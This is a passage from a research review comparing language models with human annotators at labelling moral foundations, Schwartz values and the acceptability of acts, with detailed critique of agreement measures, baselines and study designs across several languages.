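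The models did best in English, Spanish and Russian and worse in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The dilemmas were the same in each language, so this is better evidence for an effect of language than the four sets of tweets, though different people answered in each language. But predicting what somebody will do is a different task from labelling what a text expresses, and the models' predictions of people's choices were not significantly better than chance. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses the same collection to compare models' verdicts with native speakers' verdicts, again on acceptability.

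A study of sexism in Arabic shows how a test of foundation labels could work. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports each model's agreement with each of three annotators in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. In the Moroccan set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the second annotator on 83.0% of comments and with the third on 84.5%. The first annotator marked far fewer comments as sexist than the other two did, so could have agreed with the second on at most 81.5% of comments and with the third on at most 80.8%. The model therefore agreed with each of them more often than the first annotator did. It agreed less often with the Egyptian annotators, on between 66% and 75% of comments.

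Researchers also can't use human agreement in English as the baseline for other languages. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), people labelled the moral emotions in YouTube titles and thumbnails. Their agreement averaged 0.75 for Korean videos and 0.53 for American ones, perhaps because Korean thumbnails often include captions that make the emotion explicit. A model that scored 0.60 would be above the human level for the American videos but below it for the Korean ones.

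*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) includes the most direct check on moral foundation scores in a study of several languages. Two bilingual co-authors scored 40 cases from −2 to +2 on each foundation without seeing the scores from five models. The models' median scores broadly agreed with theirs, and the co-authors also had difficulty scoring the foundations on which the models disagreed most. Forty cases and two raters from the research team are too few to establish that the models score as people do.

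The table shows what kind of comparison exists in each language for moral foundations or, in German, for moralizations.

| Language | People per text | Comparison of models with people |
|---|---|---|
| English | Usually three or more on Reddit and Twitter | Direct tests of parity, with mixed results |
| German | Five, on 150 texts | Same texts and measures; the average model fell short |
| Portuguese | Two | Indirect; both models fell well short |
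| Chinese | Three | Separate measures for people and models |
| Italian, Persian | One | No human baseline |
| Polish | None; labels carried over from English | No human baseline |

Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Japanese and the major African languages appear to have no test of parity on moral foundations. In Russian, researchers have compared models with people on Schwartz values instead. Skorski and Landowska limited their ranking to English because they lacked suitable data from other cultures. The Weibo corpus is the most promising place to start because three people read every post. If its creators kept each annotator's labels from before the consensus discussions, other researchers could use them for a leave-one-out comparison.

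## Schwartz values in social media posts

Two studies used the 19-value version of Schwartz's scheme to compare GPT-4o with people on the same collection of posts from X (formerly Twitter), and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4o less than they agreed with each other. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o came closer to the average rating than individual people did. Much of the conflict arises because the first study compared GPT-4o with individuals and the second compared it with their average.

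### Choosing and rating the posts

In May 2024, 281 American X users installed a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds. After removing private, deleted and non-English posts, Epstein and colleagues had about 143,000 left. They used GPT-4o to filter out posts that most readers would find hard to follow, along with sexual, violent or derogatory ones, which removed more than a third of the posts. GPT-4o also gave each remaining post a preliminary rating from 0 to 6 on every value. For each user and each value, the researchers drew a post that GPT-4o had rated 4 or higher, so that rare values would come up often enough to study. People then rated 5,211 of these posts.

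People rated these posts much lower than GPT-4o did. For 15 of the 19 values, people gave an average rating below 2 to the posts that GPT-4o had rated 4 or higher. For humility, they rated those posts barely higher than the rest (1.43 against 1.35). Some drop is normal, because selecting posts that any one rater scored highly also selects posts which that rater scored too high by mistake. But the collection probably contains more posts that GPT-4o overrated than a random sample would, which may have lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people.

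The raters were 1,079 Americans, who each rated 30 posts in about an hour. A typical post had six raters. They first learned the values from four made-up posts and could not continue until they chose the right answers. To qualify, they then had to get at least two of four clear-cut posts right. If these were yes/no questions, someone guessing would have passed 69% of the time. The raters therefore knew the scheme but were not trained coders.

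Rating 19 values on 30 posts would take 570 answers, so raters used a branching questionnaire. It asked first about broad groups of values, then about narrower values only within the groups the rater had marked. Someone who saw no self-transcendence in a post was not asked about caring or tolerance, which were presumably scored as zero. This saves time, but if two raters disagree about a broad group, their ratings can differ on several values.

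### Ranking the values within a post

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation across the 19 values in each post.

| A person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on average ratings | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

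The first two rows are a reasonable test of parity because each compares a person with one other rater. Zero-shot GPT-4o fell short of parity by a small but statistically significant margin.

All the figures look low, partly because most ratings are zero. Suppose one person gives a post 1 for caring and 0 for everything else, while another gives it 1 for tolerance and 0 for everything else. They agree on 17 values and differ by one point on the other two, but their correlation is −0.06. If each of them also gave humility a 1, the correlation would rise to 0.44. If both marked only caring, one with a 1 and the other with a 6, their correlation would be 1.

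Rank correlation is also undefined when a rater gives all 19 values the same rating, so the analysis excluded pairs of people who both gave only zeros, even though they agreed perfectly. This is one reason the researchers call their figures a lower bound on agreement. But the correlation is also undefined when one person gives only zeros and the other marks several values, and dropping those pairs hides disagreement. The exclusions could therefore raise or lower the figures.

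They also mean that the rows of the table may cover slightly different cases. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 212,663 posts, it found at least one value in 94% of them. If it found values as often here, it caused few exclusions, while a second human rater may have caused many.

### Training on the average and on the individual

Epstein and colleagues started with 1,000 posts that each had more than six raters, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 600 where the raters agreed most. They trained the model to reproduce the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers. On 1,496 new posts, people agreed with the fine-tuned model about as well as they agreed with the average of eight or more other people. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o from below the human baseline to above it. Training on examples had also helped GPT-3.5 on the Reddit comments.

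Comparing the fine-tuned model with a single other person is too generous to the model, because it learned to give averages, and people tend to agree more with an average than with another individual. The fairer baseline is 0.260, which the model exceeded. That baseline may be a little low, because the researchers also rounded the human averages. Rounding turns every average below one half into zero, which removes differences that a ranking could have used.

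The researchers then tried to predict how each individual would rate a post. Every participant answered 25 calibration questions about how strongly a given post expressed a given value. One question asked how strongly a post expressed pleasure when it said only that the writer was getting the nice plates out for the holidays, and another asked how strongly a story about a couple finding their lost cat expressed stimulation. For each of the 19 values, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a person's rating of a post from the fine-tuned model's ratings of that post and the person's 25 answers.

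It is unclear how much of the improvement from 0.294 to 0.334 comes from information about the individual. The forests were trained on people's ratings of 3,000 posts, five times as many as the fine-tuned model was trained on, and they usually gave most weight to that model's rating of the value in question. Comparing them with a forest trained on the same posts without the 25 answers would show what those answers add. The test used new posts from the same people's ratings, so predictions for someone new might be worse. The questions cover only 12 of the 19 values and leave out humility, on which the raters differed especially widely.

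A much smaller study also found that information about the rater helps. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, had five people label the values in 50 answers from a Dutch survey on energy policy. Their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.01). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, predicted each person's labels with an average F1 of 0.22 when given only the text. With ten examples of how that person had labelled sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics, its F1 rose to 0.35. But one of the ten examples was always the text being labelled, so this method requires the person to label each new text in those four ways first.

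*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) studies written descriptions of a person's values, which a model infers from that person's earlier ratings. It reports that these descriptions keep at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings and contain more information than demographics do about how the person rates.

### Error against the average

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues wanted to let people reorder their feeds by the values they care about, so they needed ratings for every post. They used GPT-4o without fine-tuning, with a prompt that defined all 19 values and included two example posts the researchers had rated themselves. The input also included any images and the titles of linked pages. The prompt counted a value only if the post supported it. Epstein and colleagues had earlier selected posts with a prompt that counted both support and opposition, so a post that mocks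 tradition would express tradition under that prompt but not under the one Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used.

To check the ratings, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used about 4,500 of the posts, each rated by at least four people. They compared GPT-4o's ratings with the average of the people's ratings for each post, and each person's ratings with the average of the other people's.

| Error against the average | People | GPT-4o |
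|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Root-mean-square error | 1.74 | 1.45 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large misses more weight. GPT-4o did better overall on both measures. By mean absolute error, people were ahead only on stimulation, achievement and personal security. (The main text of the paper names hedonism instead of personal security, but the detailed results show GPT-4o ahead on hedonism.)

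A model can get close to the average of people's ratings by giving middling answers. Suppose four people rate how strongly a post expresses humility as 0, 0, 4 and 4, and a model rates it 2. The average is 2, so the model's error is 0. Each person is compared with the average of the other three, which is 2.67 for someone who answered 0 and 1.33 for someone who answered 4, so each person's error is 2.67. The model has a lower error than every person even though its rating matches nobody's and each person's rating matches one of the others.

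This follows from the choice of target. Calderon and colleagues prove that when their test uses root-mean-square distance, a model that always gives the annotators' average gets the best possible score. In the humility example, the model's distance from any three of the annotators is 2, while each annotator's distance from the other three is 3.27, so the model would score better than all four.

Low ratings make the mean absolute error an even easier test. Since no rating is below zero, a program that always answered 0 would have a mean absolute error equal to people's average rating. Averaged over the 19 values, people's rating was 1.57 where GPT-4o's preliminary rating was 4 or higher and 0.72 elsewhere. If GPT-4o had given such high ratings in an eighth of cases, people's average rating would be about 0.83, and the program would have a lower error than both people and GPT-4o without detecting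 any values. Its error would still be lower than people's if the share were as high as two fifths. The root-mean-square error is a better guide because it penalises the program more heavily for failing to detect values that people rated highly.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. In the first, zero-shot GPT-4o was worse than another person at ranking the values as an individual would. In the second, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the group's average than an individual's were. The examples and images in the second study may also have improved the ratings. To check this, researchers would have to score that version of GPT-4o by its rank correlation with individuals.

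The fine-tuned model did better than people on both kinds of measure. Its mean absolute error was 0.763, compared with 1.113 for people, and it was ahead on all 19 values. This lead is somewhat inflated because Epstein and colleagues scored the model against the raters' rounded average, but scored each person against the unrounded average of the other raters. If five of six raters give 0 and one gives 1, a model that answers 0 has no error, while a person who gives the same answer has an error of 0.2.

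Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the ratings without relying on an average. They showed 141 people two versions of their own feed, one in X's usual order and one sorted by a value that mattered to them, and asked which contained more of that value. People chose the sorted feed 76% of the time. They did so 100% of the time for preservation of nature, but only 47% of the time, close to chance, for avoiding upsetting others. Each feed showed only the top 20 of about 270 posts. The test shows that, for most of the values, GPT-4o can find posts that strongly express them, but it provides little evidence about its ratings of more ordinary posts.

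### Why people see different values

Epstein and colleagues found that, for eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. These were self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, achievement, dominance, resources, personal security and societal security. Republicans were more likely to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, concern for nature and both kinds of self-direction. Age made almost no difference.

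The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto posts. Some people may also give high ratings to everything, whether they are describing themselves or a post. But that habit should have produced a link between people's own values and their ratings of posts for most of the 19 values. Only eight showed one, and none of those belongs to the self-transcendence group, which includes caring and tolerance.

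Raters' comments show other sources of disagreement. One post warned that a solar storm would soon reach Earth. One rater saw care for others in the decision to share the news, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and a love of nature. In another post, a newly drafted American football player thanked a primary school teacher. One rater focused on the thanks and saw caring and dependability, while another focused on the player's success and saw achievement.

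Clearer instructions might settle some of these cases, for example by specifying whether raters should label the act of posting or the event the post describes. In the German study of moralizations, the annotators who knew the project's definition best agreed with each other most. Disagreement after a short introduction therefore doesn't show how much raters would still disagree after longer training.

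### Doing without a single true label

Epstein and colleagues argue that many posts have no single correct rating, because readers' backgrounds affect how they understand both the post and the value. Earlier classifiers for Schwartz values were built as if each text had one right answer. If some people see a call for humility in a post about invisible disabilities and others don't, using the majority label treats the minority's reading as an error. A model trained on such labels will suit some readers better than others, and its score against the majority will not show this.

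Without that assumption, a researcher can no longer report how common caring is on X, only how common it looks to a particular group of readers. Careless raters also become harder to tell from those with an unusual outlook, because a personalised model tries to predict both. Each person's own rating becomes the reference label, so if someone would rate the same post differently a week later, no model can match both answers. Asking people to rate some posts twice would show how high a personalised model could score.

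Researchers who want a model to preserve differences of opinion also need a test that doesn't reward it for giving the average. The standard version of the successor to the Alternative Annotator Test checks only whether a model preserves what raters have in common, so Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a model also fails if it makes the ratings agree much more than people's ratings do. This could catch a model that keeps answering 2 when people are split between 0 and 4. They recommend their test only where people's Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.2. The rank correlation of 0.201 doesn't show whether these posts meet that threshold, because it measures only the order of values within a post and not how high the ratings are.

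## Schwartz values in short Russian texts and long interviews

Epstein and colleagues found that people often disagreed when they could mark any mix of 19 values in English social media posts. Choosing a single value is a narrower task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's original ten values each text expressed most clearly. One text advises people to study and gain knowledge on their own, and the expected answer was self-direction. The models also named a second and third choice. They saw the names of the values but no definitions or examples.

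### Texts on which two models agreed

The researchers started with 70,649 texts, mostly from collections of messages that were on sensitive topics or considered inappropriate. ValueLlama, a model specialised in identifying values, labelled the texts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then relabelled 43,165 of them and could answer that a text expressed no value. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 of these, about a third, and only those texts remained eligible. GPT-4.1-mini chose a different value for about 47% and found no value in about 19%.

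The researchers took 100 of the highest-scoring eligible texts for each value and used the label the two models had agreed on as the reference. Twelve people then labelled the texts independently, two people per text, using a guide with definitions and examples. Their labels served as a check and did not change the reference.

| Comparison | Same value chosen |
|---|---|
| One person with the other person | 62.4% (kappa 0.582) |
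| A person with the reference label | 78.1% |
| The average model with the reference label | 68.3% |
| The best model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, with the reference label | 85.9% |

The average leaves out one model that gave a usable answer for only 58% of the texts.

Gemma's 85.9% is higher than both human figures, but it doesn't show that Gemma is better than people at recognising values. The 62.4% is the agreement between two individuals, whereas Gemma was scored against a label that two annotators had already agreed on. The 78.1% uses the same reference label as Gemma's score, but that label came from language models. A person who read a text differently from ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini was marked wrong even if their reading was better. Another language model is more likely to agree with those two models.

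Chetvergov and colleagues stress that at least one of the two people chose the reference label for 95% of the texts. This adds little to the 78.1% figure, because if two people each match the reference label 78% of the time, independently of each other, at least one of them will match it 95% of the time.

A fairer test would compare Gemma with individual people. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed, but the published figures set a lower limit. Gemma missed the reference label on 14% of the texts and people missed it on 22%. Even if they never missed it on the same text, Gemma and a person would both have chosen it on the remaining 64%. Gemma therefore agreed with people at least slightly more often than people agreed with each other. The real figure is probably higher, because models and people tended to miss the reference label on the same texts. The average model chose it for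 71% of the texts where both people chose it, but for only about 53% of those where neither did.

So Gemma reached parity on these 1,000 texts, but the average model did not. The same kind of calculation puts the average model's agreement with a person between 54% and 62%. The upper figure assumes that whenever the model missed the reference label, it gave the same label as the dissenting person.

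Gemma's result may not carry over to other texts, because the selection excluded any text on which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini disagreed, even if people found it easy. This removed many of the texts most likely to mislead another model. The selection was also stricter for some values than for others. The two models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled power, but on only 19% of those it had labelled stimulation.

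### Confusion between neighbouring values

Of the models' wrong answers, 50.9% fell on one of the two values next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine values, about 22% would fall on a neighbour. Some models overuse certain labels, which could raise the share by accident, so the researchers reshuffled each model's wrong answers many times, keeping the number of errors for each value and the number of times the model wrongly gave each label. In the reshuffled data, 24.4% of errors fell on a neighbour. Only 6.4% of the actual errors fell on the opposite value, compared with an expected 10.8%.

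When a model wrongly chose a neighbouring value, the reference label was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors. The models often identified the right part of the circle but ranked the wrong value first.

If the boundary between two values were simply vague, models should confuse them about equally often in both directions. For several pairs, they didn't.

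| Reference label | Model's answer | Share of texts with that reference label | Same confusion in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The researchers read 62 texts that at least half the models had mislabelled in the same way. In 23, the models treated concern for everyone as care for particular people, and so chose benevolence instead of universalism. In 11, they gave more weight to the safety that a rule brings than to the duty to follow it. In nine, they treated protection as domination, and so chose power instead of security.

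One-way confusions distort counts because they don't cancel out. Universalism was the reference label for 10% of the texts but made up only 5.8% of the models' answers. When a model did answer universalism, it was right 83% of the time. Merging the ten values into the four higher groups would leave 55.5% of the errors in place, because they crossed from one group into another. For example, security and power are neighbouring values, but security belongs to conservation and power to self-enhancement. Overall, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

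Bad reference labels are unlikely to explain these confusions. Eight of them were statistically robust on the full set, and all eight remained so on the 611 texts for which both people had independently chosen the reference label.

How often the models confused one value with another varied greatly. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma rarely made most of these mistakes. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Chetvergov and colleagues describe the boundary between stimulation and hedonism as ambiguous in both directions, but this is partly because they averaged models that make opposite errors. Granite alone accounts for almost a fifth of the cases where stimulation was labelled as hedonism, and SOLAR for about a quarter of the reverse cases. Models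 from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families, so a researcher can't correct one model's counts using another's error rates.

### Ordinary Russian posts

Milkova and Rudnev (2026) used posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*. They removed spam and kept posts that seemed to express a value or concerned politics, without requiring two models to agree on a post.

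The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with crowdworkers at finding posts that express any value at all. Three crowdworkers labelled each post and GPT-3.5 labelled it three times, and the researchers scored both majority labels against the majority label of three experts. Both had an F1 of 0.65, so GPT-3.5 did as well as the crowdworkers, though not necessarily as well as an expert. Crowdworkers overlooked values in posts about politics, parental pride and enjoying life, while GPT-3.5 often wrongly found values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases.

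GPT-4 then labelled the ten separate values, five times for each post. Experts first checked one value at a time, with 200 posts for each value. Their kappa averaged 0.30 and was 0.09 for conformity. Three other experts labelled a new sample of 1,000 posts and could give each post several values. Their kappa averaged 0.49 over the ten values. Milkova and Rudnev report a kappa of 0.60 for this second group, which appears to come from pooling all the labels. Pooling raises kappa because coders also get credit for marking common values often and rare ones seldom.

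On those 1,000 posts, GPT-4's majority label had an F1 of 0.53 against the experts' majority. Since kappa can't exceed F1, the experts' average F1 with each other was at least 0.60. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, even though comparing it with a majority label should have raised its score. It came closest on benevolence (F1 0.75, expert kappa 0.75) and did much worse than the experts on hedonism (0.34 against 0.60) and tradition (0.43 against 0.62).

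Gemma's better result on the selected texts can't be attributed to the selection alone, because Gemma is a newer model and had a different task. The form of the question clearly matters. When GPT-4 could assign several values to a post, it used the universalism label about five times as often as a majority of experts did in the one-value-at-a-time check. It found every case the experts had found, but only 19% of its universalism labels were correct. The models in the recognition study, by contrast, used universalism too rarely. Models may drop universalism in favour of benevolence when they have to choose one value, and may add it wherever a text shows kindness when they can choose both.

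Merging the ten values into the four higher groups raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.53 to 0.64, though part of that rise comes automatically from using broader categories. The remaining errors again leaned towards openness to change, which GPT-4 assigned in about 10% of cases where experts saw conservation or self-transcendence. For example, experts classed a post about badly wanting to be healthy as conservation, presumably because they saw a fear of illness in it, while GPT-4 seems to have treated it as self-improvement.

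Better instructions can reduce such errors. In a later study of non-English posts, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), the same two researchers repeatedly examined the models' mistakes and revised the prompts. With the revised prompts, the models wrongly assigned fewer values and agreed more closely with the experts.

### The three main values in an interview

A two-hour interview contains much more evidence about someone's values than a post does, but little of it is explicit. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 Chinese-language interviews with people in China about their hopes, their anxieties and the problems their families faced. The experts and models worked from English translations.

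Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently marked the most prominent values in each interview. They chose from 58 detailed values, which the researchers mapped to Schwartz's ten. The three values with the most support became the reference label. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was 0.389, so they often disagreed.

The researchers tested four downloadable models and scored each model's top three values using F1, Jaccard and rank-biased overlap. If a model gets two of the three values right, its F1 is 0.67. Its Jaccard score is the number of shared values divided by the number of different values in the two lists, which is two out of four, or 0.50. Rank-biased overlap also depends on order and gives most weight to the top of the list. The researchers used the leave-one-out method to calculate a human baseline.

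| Score out of 100 | F1 | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert against the others | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

Qwen almost matched the average expert at finding the three values. The gap in F1 is about half a value over all 12 interviews, far too small to show that either is better. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were scored against the combined judgments of six experts, while each expert was scored against those of only five. A better model could exceed the experts' score, which Kostina and colleagues call a ceiling, because that score is an average.

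A researcher could use Qwen to list an interviewee's values about as well as a single expert would, but could not rely on it to rank them, because no model came close to the experts at ranking.

Picking three of the ten values at random would give an expected F1 of 30, so the DeepSeek model, at the low end of the table, did worse than chance. It was the smallest of the four models, and it sometimes produced unusable text, so the researchers had to rerun it.

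Each model's score is an average over eight setups, which combined four prompts with either the whole interview or segments of it. The best setup gave the models a short profile of the interviewee and the whole transcript, and its average F1 across the four models was 49.0. One prompt imitated the experts' procedure by starting from the 58 detailed values. It didn't improve the results, and with segmented interviews it had the lowest score, 41.3.

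A majority vote among three models raised F1 by 9.5 points over the single models' average. That average was about 46, so the typical combination scored about 55.5, roughly the same as Qwen alone. Combining models helps a researcher who doesn't know which one is best, but these results don't show that it beats a good single model.

### Whether the models were unsure where the experts were

Kostina and colleagues also tested whether models are uncertain about the same values on which experts disagree. They measured a model's uncertainty by how much its choice of each value varied across the eight setups, and compared this with the variation among the six experts. If the two match, a researcher could use a model's uncertainty to find the passages that need a second human reader.

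The rank correlation between the two was 0.46 for Qwen, 0.38 for Mistral, 0.33 for Llama and 0.31 for DeepSeek. Even these modest figures may be too high. If a value is either chosen or not, its standard deviation depends only on how often it is chosen. A value that no expert and no setup ever picks has a standard deviation of zero for both, and this alone raises the correlation. A model that picks roughly the right values will therefore seem to share some of the experts' uncertainty, even if it cannot distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

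The amount of variation is no better a guide. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts (median standard deviation 0.254 against 0.252) but scored worst on every other measure. Llama and Qwen varied less than the experts, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or may be biased towards security. People asked about anxieties and family problems are likely to talk about safety, and a model may label their answers by the literal content, while an ethnographer looks for the motive behind them. In the Russian studies, models leaned towards openness to change instead, so researchers could not apply the same correction everywhere.

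### What people want from AI

Short survey answers are easier to code than interviews, because people state their wishes directly. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from an international survey that asked how an AI model should behave. They adapted a codebook based on Schwartz's values and added codes specific to AI. For each code, an annotator recorded whether the person wanted it, rejected it, had mixed feelings about it or didn't mention it.

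One person and a language model each coded all the answers, and a second person independently coded a tenth of them. On that tenth, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between person and model. Over the full set, kappa between the first coder and the model was 0.51, so the model seems to agree with a person about as well as another person does.

However, the first coder had seen the model's labels before coding the full set. She noticed that this made her more alert to requests for obedience, and she may have picked up other habits from the model without realizing it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the second coder never saw the model's labels, so the kappa of 0.49 is a cleaner check on the first coder's work. To fix the comparison with the model, they would also need to report the second coder's agreement with the model separately.

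The human baseline was also lower than it could have been. The two people consistently interpreted some codes differently, such as the one that combines helpfulness, friendship and love, and the researchers expect the two would have agreed more if they had discussed the codebook. A model that matches this baseline could therefore still fall short of the agreement between people who have settled what the codes mean.

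The model assigned more codes than the first coder did, although it was told to mark only what an answer explicitly stated. Nine of the ten most common codes were still the same, so the two gave a similar picture of what people want most. Five of the first coder's ten most common codes, including truthfulness and usefulness, fall outside the codebook's Schwartz categories. The researchers weighted kappa towards common codes, so the result is less informative about Schwartz values than the codebook's origin suggests.

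### Approving a label and choosing one

The first coder's experience also helps explain why people often approve labels they would not have chosen themselves. The graduate students who checked the models' labels for *The Staircase of Ethics* approved more than 80% of them. That is far above the 62.4% agreement between two people who independently labelled the Russian texts, but checking a label is much easier than choosing one.

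Suppose a text expresses benevolence and universalism equally well. If two annotators independently pick one of these values at random, they will agree half the time. If a researcher instead shows them either label and asks whether it fits, both will always say yes. Approval rates can therefore be higher than agreement between independent annotators, because people can approve any defensible label without having to choose the same one.

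The questionnaire's wording made approval even easier. Students were told to judge whether the assigned value was the most appropriate of those listed, but they could answer only that the behaviour "aligns with" the value or does not. In one dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to isolate a contagious patient by force to protect a village, and the models had labelled isolating the patient as care. A student who would have chosen authority could still agree that protecting the village aligns with care.

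The material also made agreement more likely, because GPT-4o had written the dilemmas as conflicts between two values and the text often came close to naming them. In one, the choice was whether to put kindness to a hungry stranger ahead of one's own wellbeing, and the label for giving the stranger a sandwich was benevolence. The researchers had adopted nearly all the final labels because at least two of three models agreed on them, so the approval rates don't show how often people would accept a single model's answer.

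Approval can still be useful to a researcher who only needs labels that a reasonable reader would accept. To learn how demanding the evaluators are, the researcher could mix in labels chosen by people and deliberately wrong ones, without telling the evaluators which are which. An approval rate of 80% would mean much less if evaluators approved half of the wrong labels than if they rejected nearly all of them.

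## Ratings of how acceptable an act is

Psychologists usually ask people to rate how acceptable an act is and average the ratings. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) compared such averages with ratings from GPT-3.5. The 464 short scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. Ratings ran from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral), and the correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and the human averages was 0.95.

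*How are those AI participants doing anyway?* gave GPT-3.5 four rated examples in each prompt, drawn from 16 that the researchers had set aside. The researchers also checked whether GPT had memorised the scenarios by giving it the opening words and looking at how it continued. In the one dataset that they split by age and gender, the correlation between GPT's ratings and people's stayed above 0.93 in every group. GPT-3.5 differed from people mainly where moral intuitions conflict. It judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, and unlike them, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team.

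Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend so much on obvious features, such as a deliberate act and a vulnerable victim.

### What a correlation of 0.95 can hide

Pearson's correlation, which they used, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are −4, −2, 0 and 2, and a model's ratings are −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though the model's ratings are much milder than people's and differ from them by 1.5 points on average.

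A correlation can also be high because the acts differ so much that anyone could put them in roughly the right order. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and four models rate 30 of the same scenarios, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. But none of the 30 acts was morally middling, since people's average rating was 2.4 or higher for the 16 good acts and −1.96 or lower for the 14 bad ones. A program that answered +1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with people, as high as the best models.

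In the published averages, the ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a correlation with people's ratings of about 0.56 among the bad acts and −0.09 among the good ones. Each group contains few acts, and their ratings are similar, so low correlations are not surprising. Still, the near-perfect overall correlation shows little more than that the model could tell good acts from bad ones.

The models in these studies gave more extreme ratings than people did. GPT-4o-mini rated all 14 bad acts lower and 15 of the 16 good acts higher. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o when they compared the models with the average ratings of 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

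The university also points out that one model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. This criticism is weaker, because the human ratings are averages over hundreds of people, and such averages almost never tie. One person answering in whole numbers from −4 to +4 couldn't use more than nine scores either.

Averages also hide disagreement, as with the Schwartz ratings of social media posts, and asking a model the same question many times doesn't reproduce that disagreement. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times, with settings that made its answers as varied as possible, and compared its answers with those of 19 populations. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, depending on the moral foundation. They liken the procedure to repeatedly asking one participant the same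 question.

### Changing an act by changing a word

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models would still agree with people when small edits changed the scenarios' meaning. They reworded each of the 30 scenarios, sometimes changing a single letter. They recruited 400 Americans online, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the reworded acts. The instructions to both people and models warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that the strange words were not errors.

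Ratings of six of the acts show what happened.

| Original act / reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win / running the course to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
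| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Shielding a partner / one's money from falling debris | 3.12 / 0.00 | 4.00 / 3.85 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon in order to win it as unacceptable. Its rating of the rat traps is easier to defend, because it was milder than the rating for cats and someone who understands the sentence may still object to killing rats.

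The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings. The third column shows the correlation each model would have had with people's ratings of the reworded acts if it had repeated its ratings of the originals.

| | Original acts | Reworded acts | Reworded acts, if it had ignored the change | Average shift in rating |
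|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
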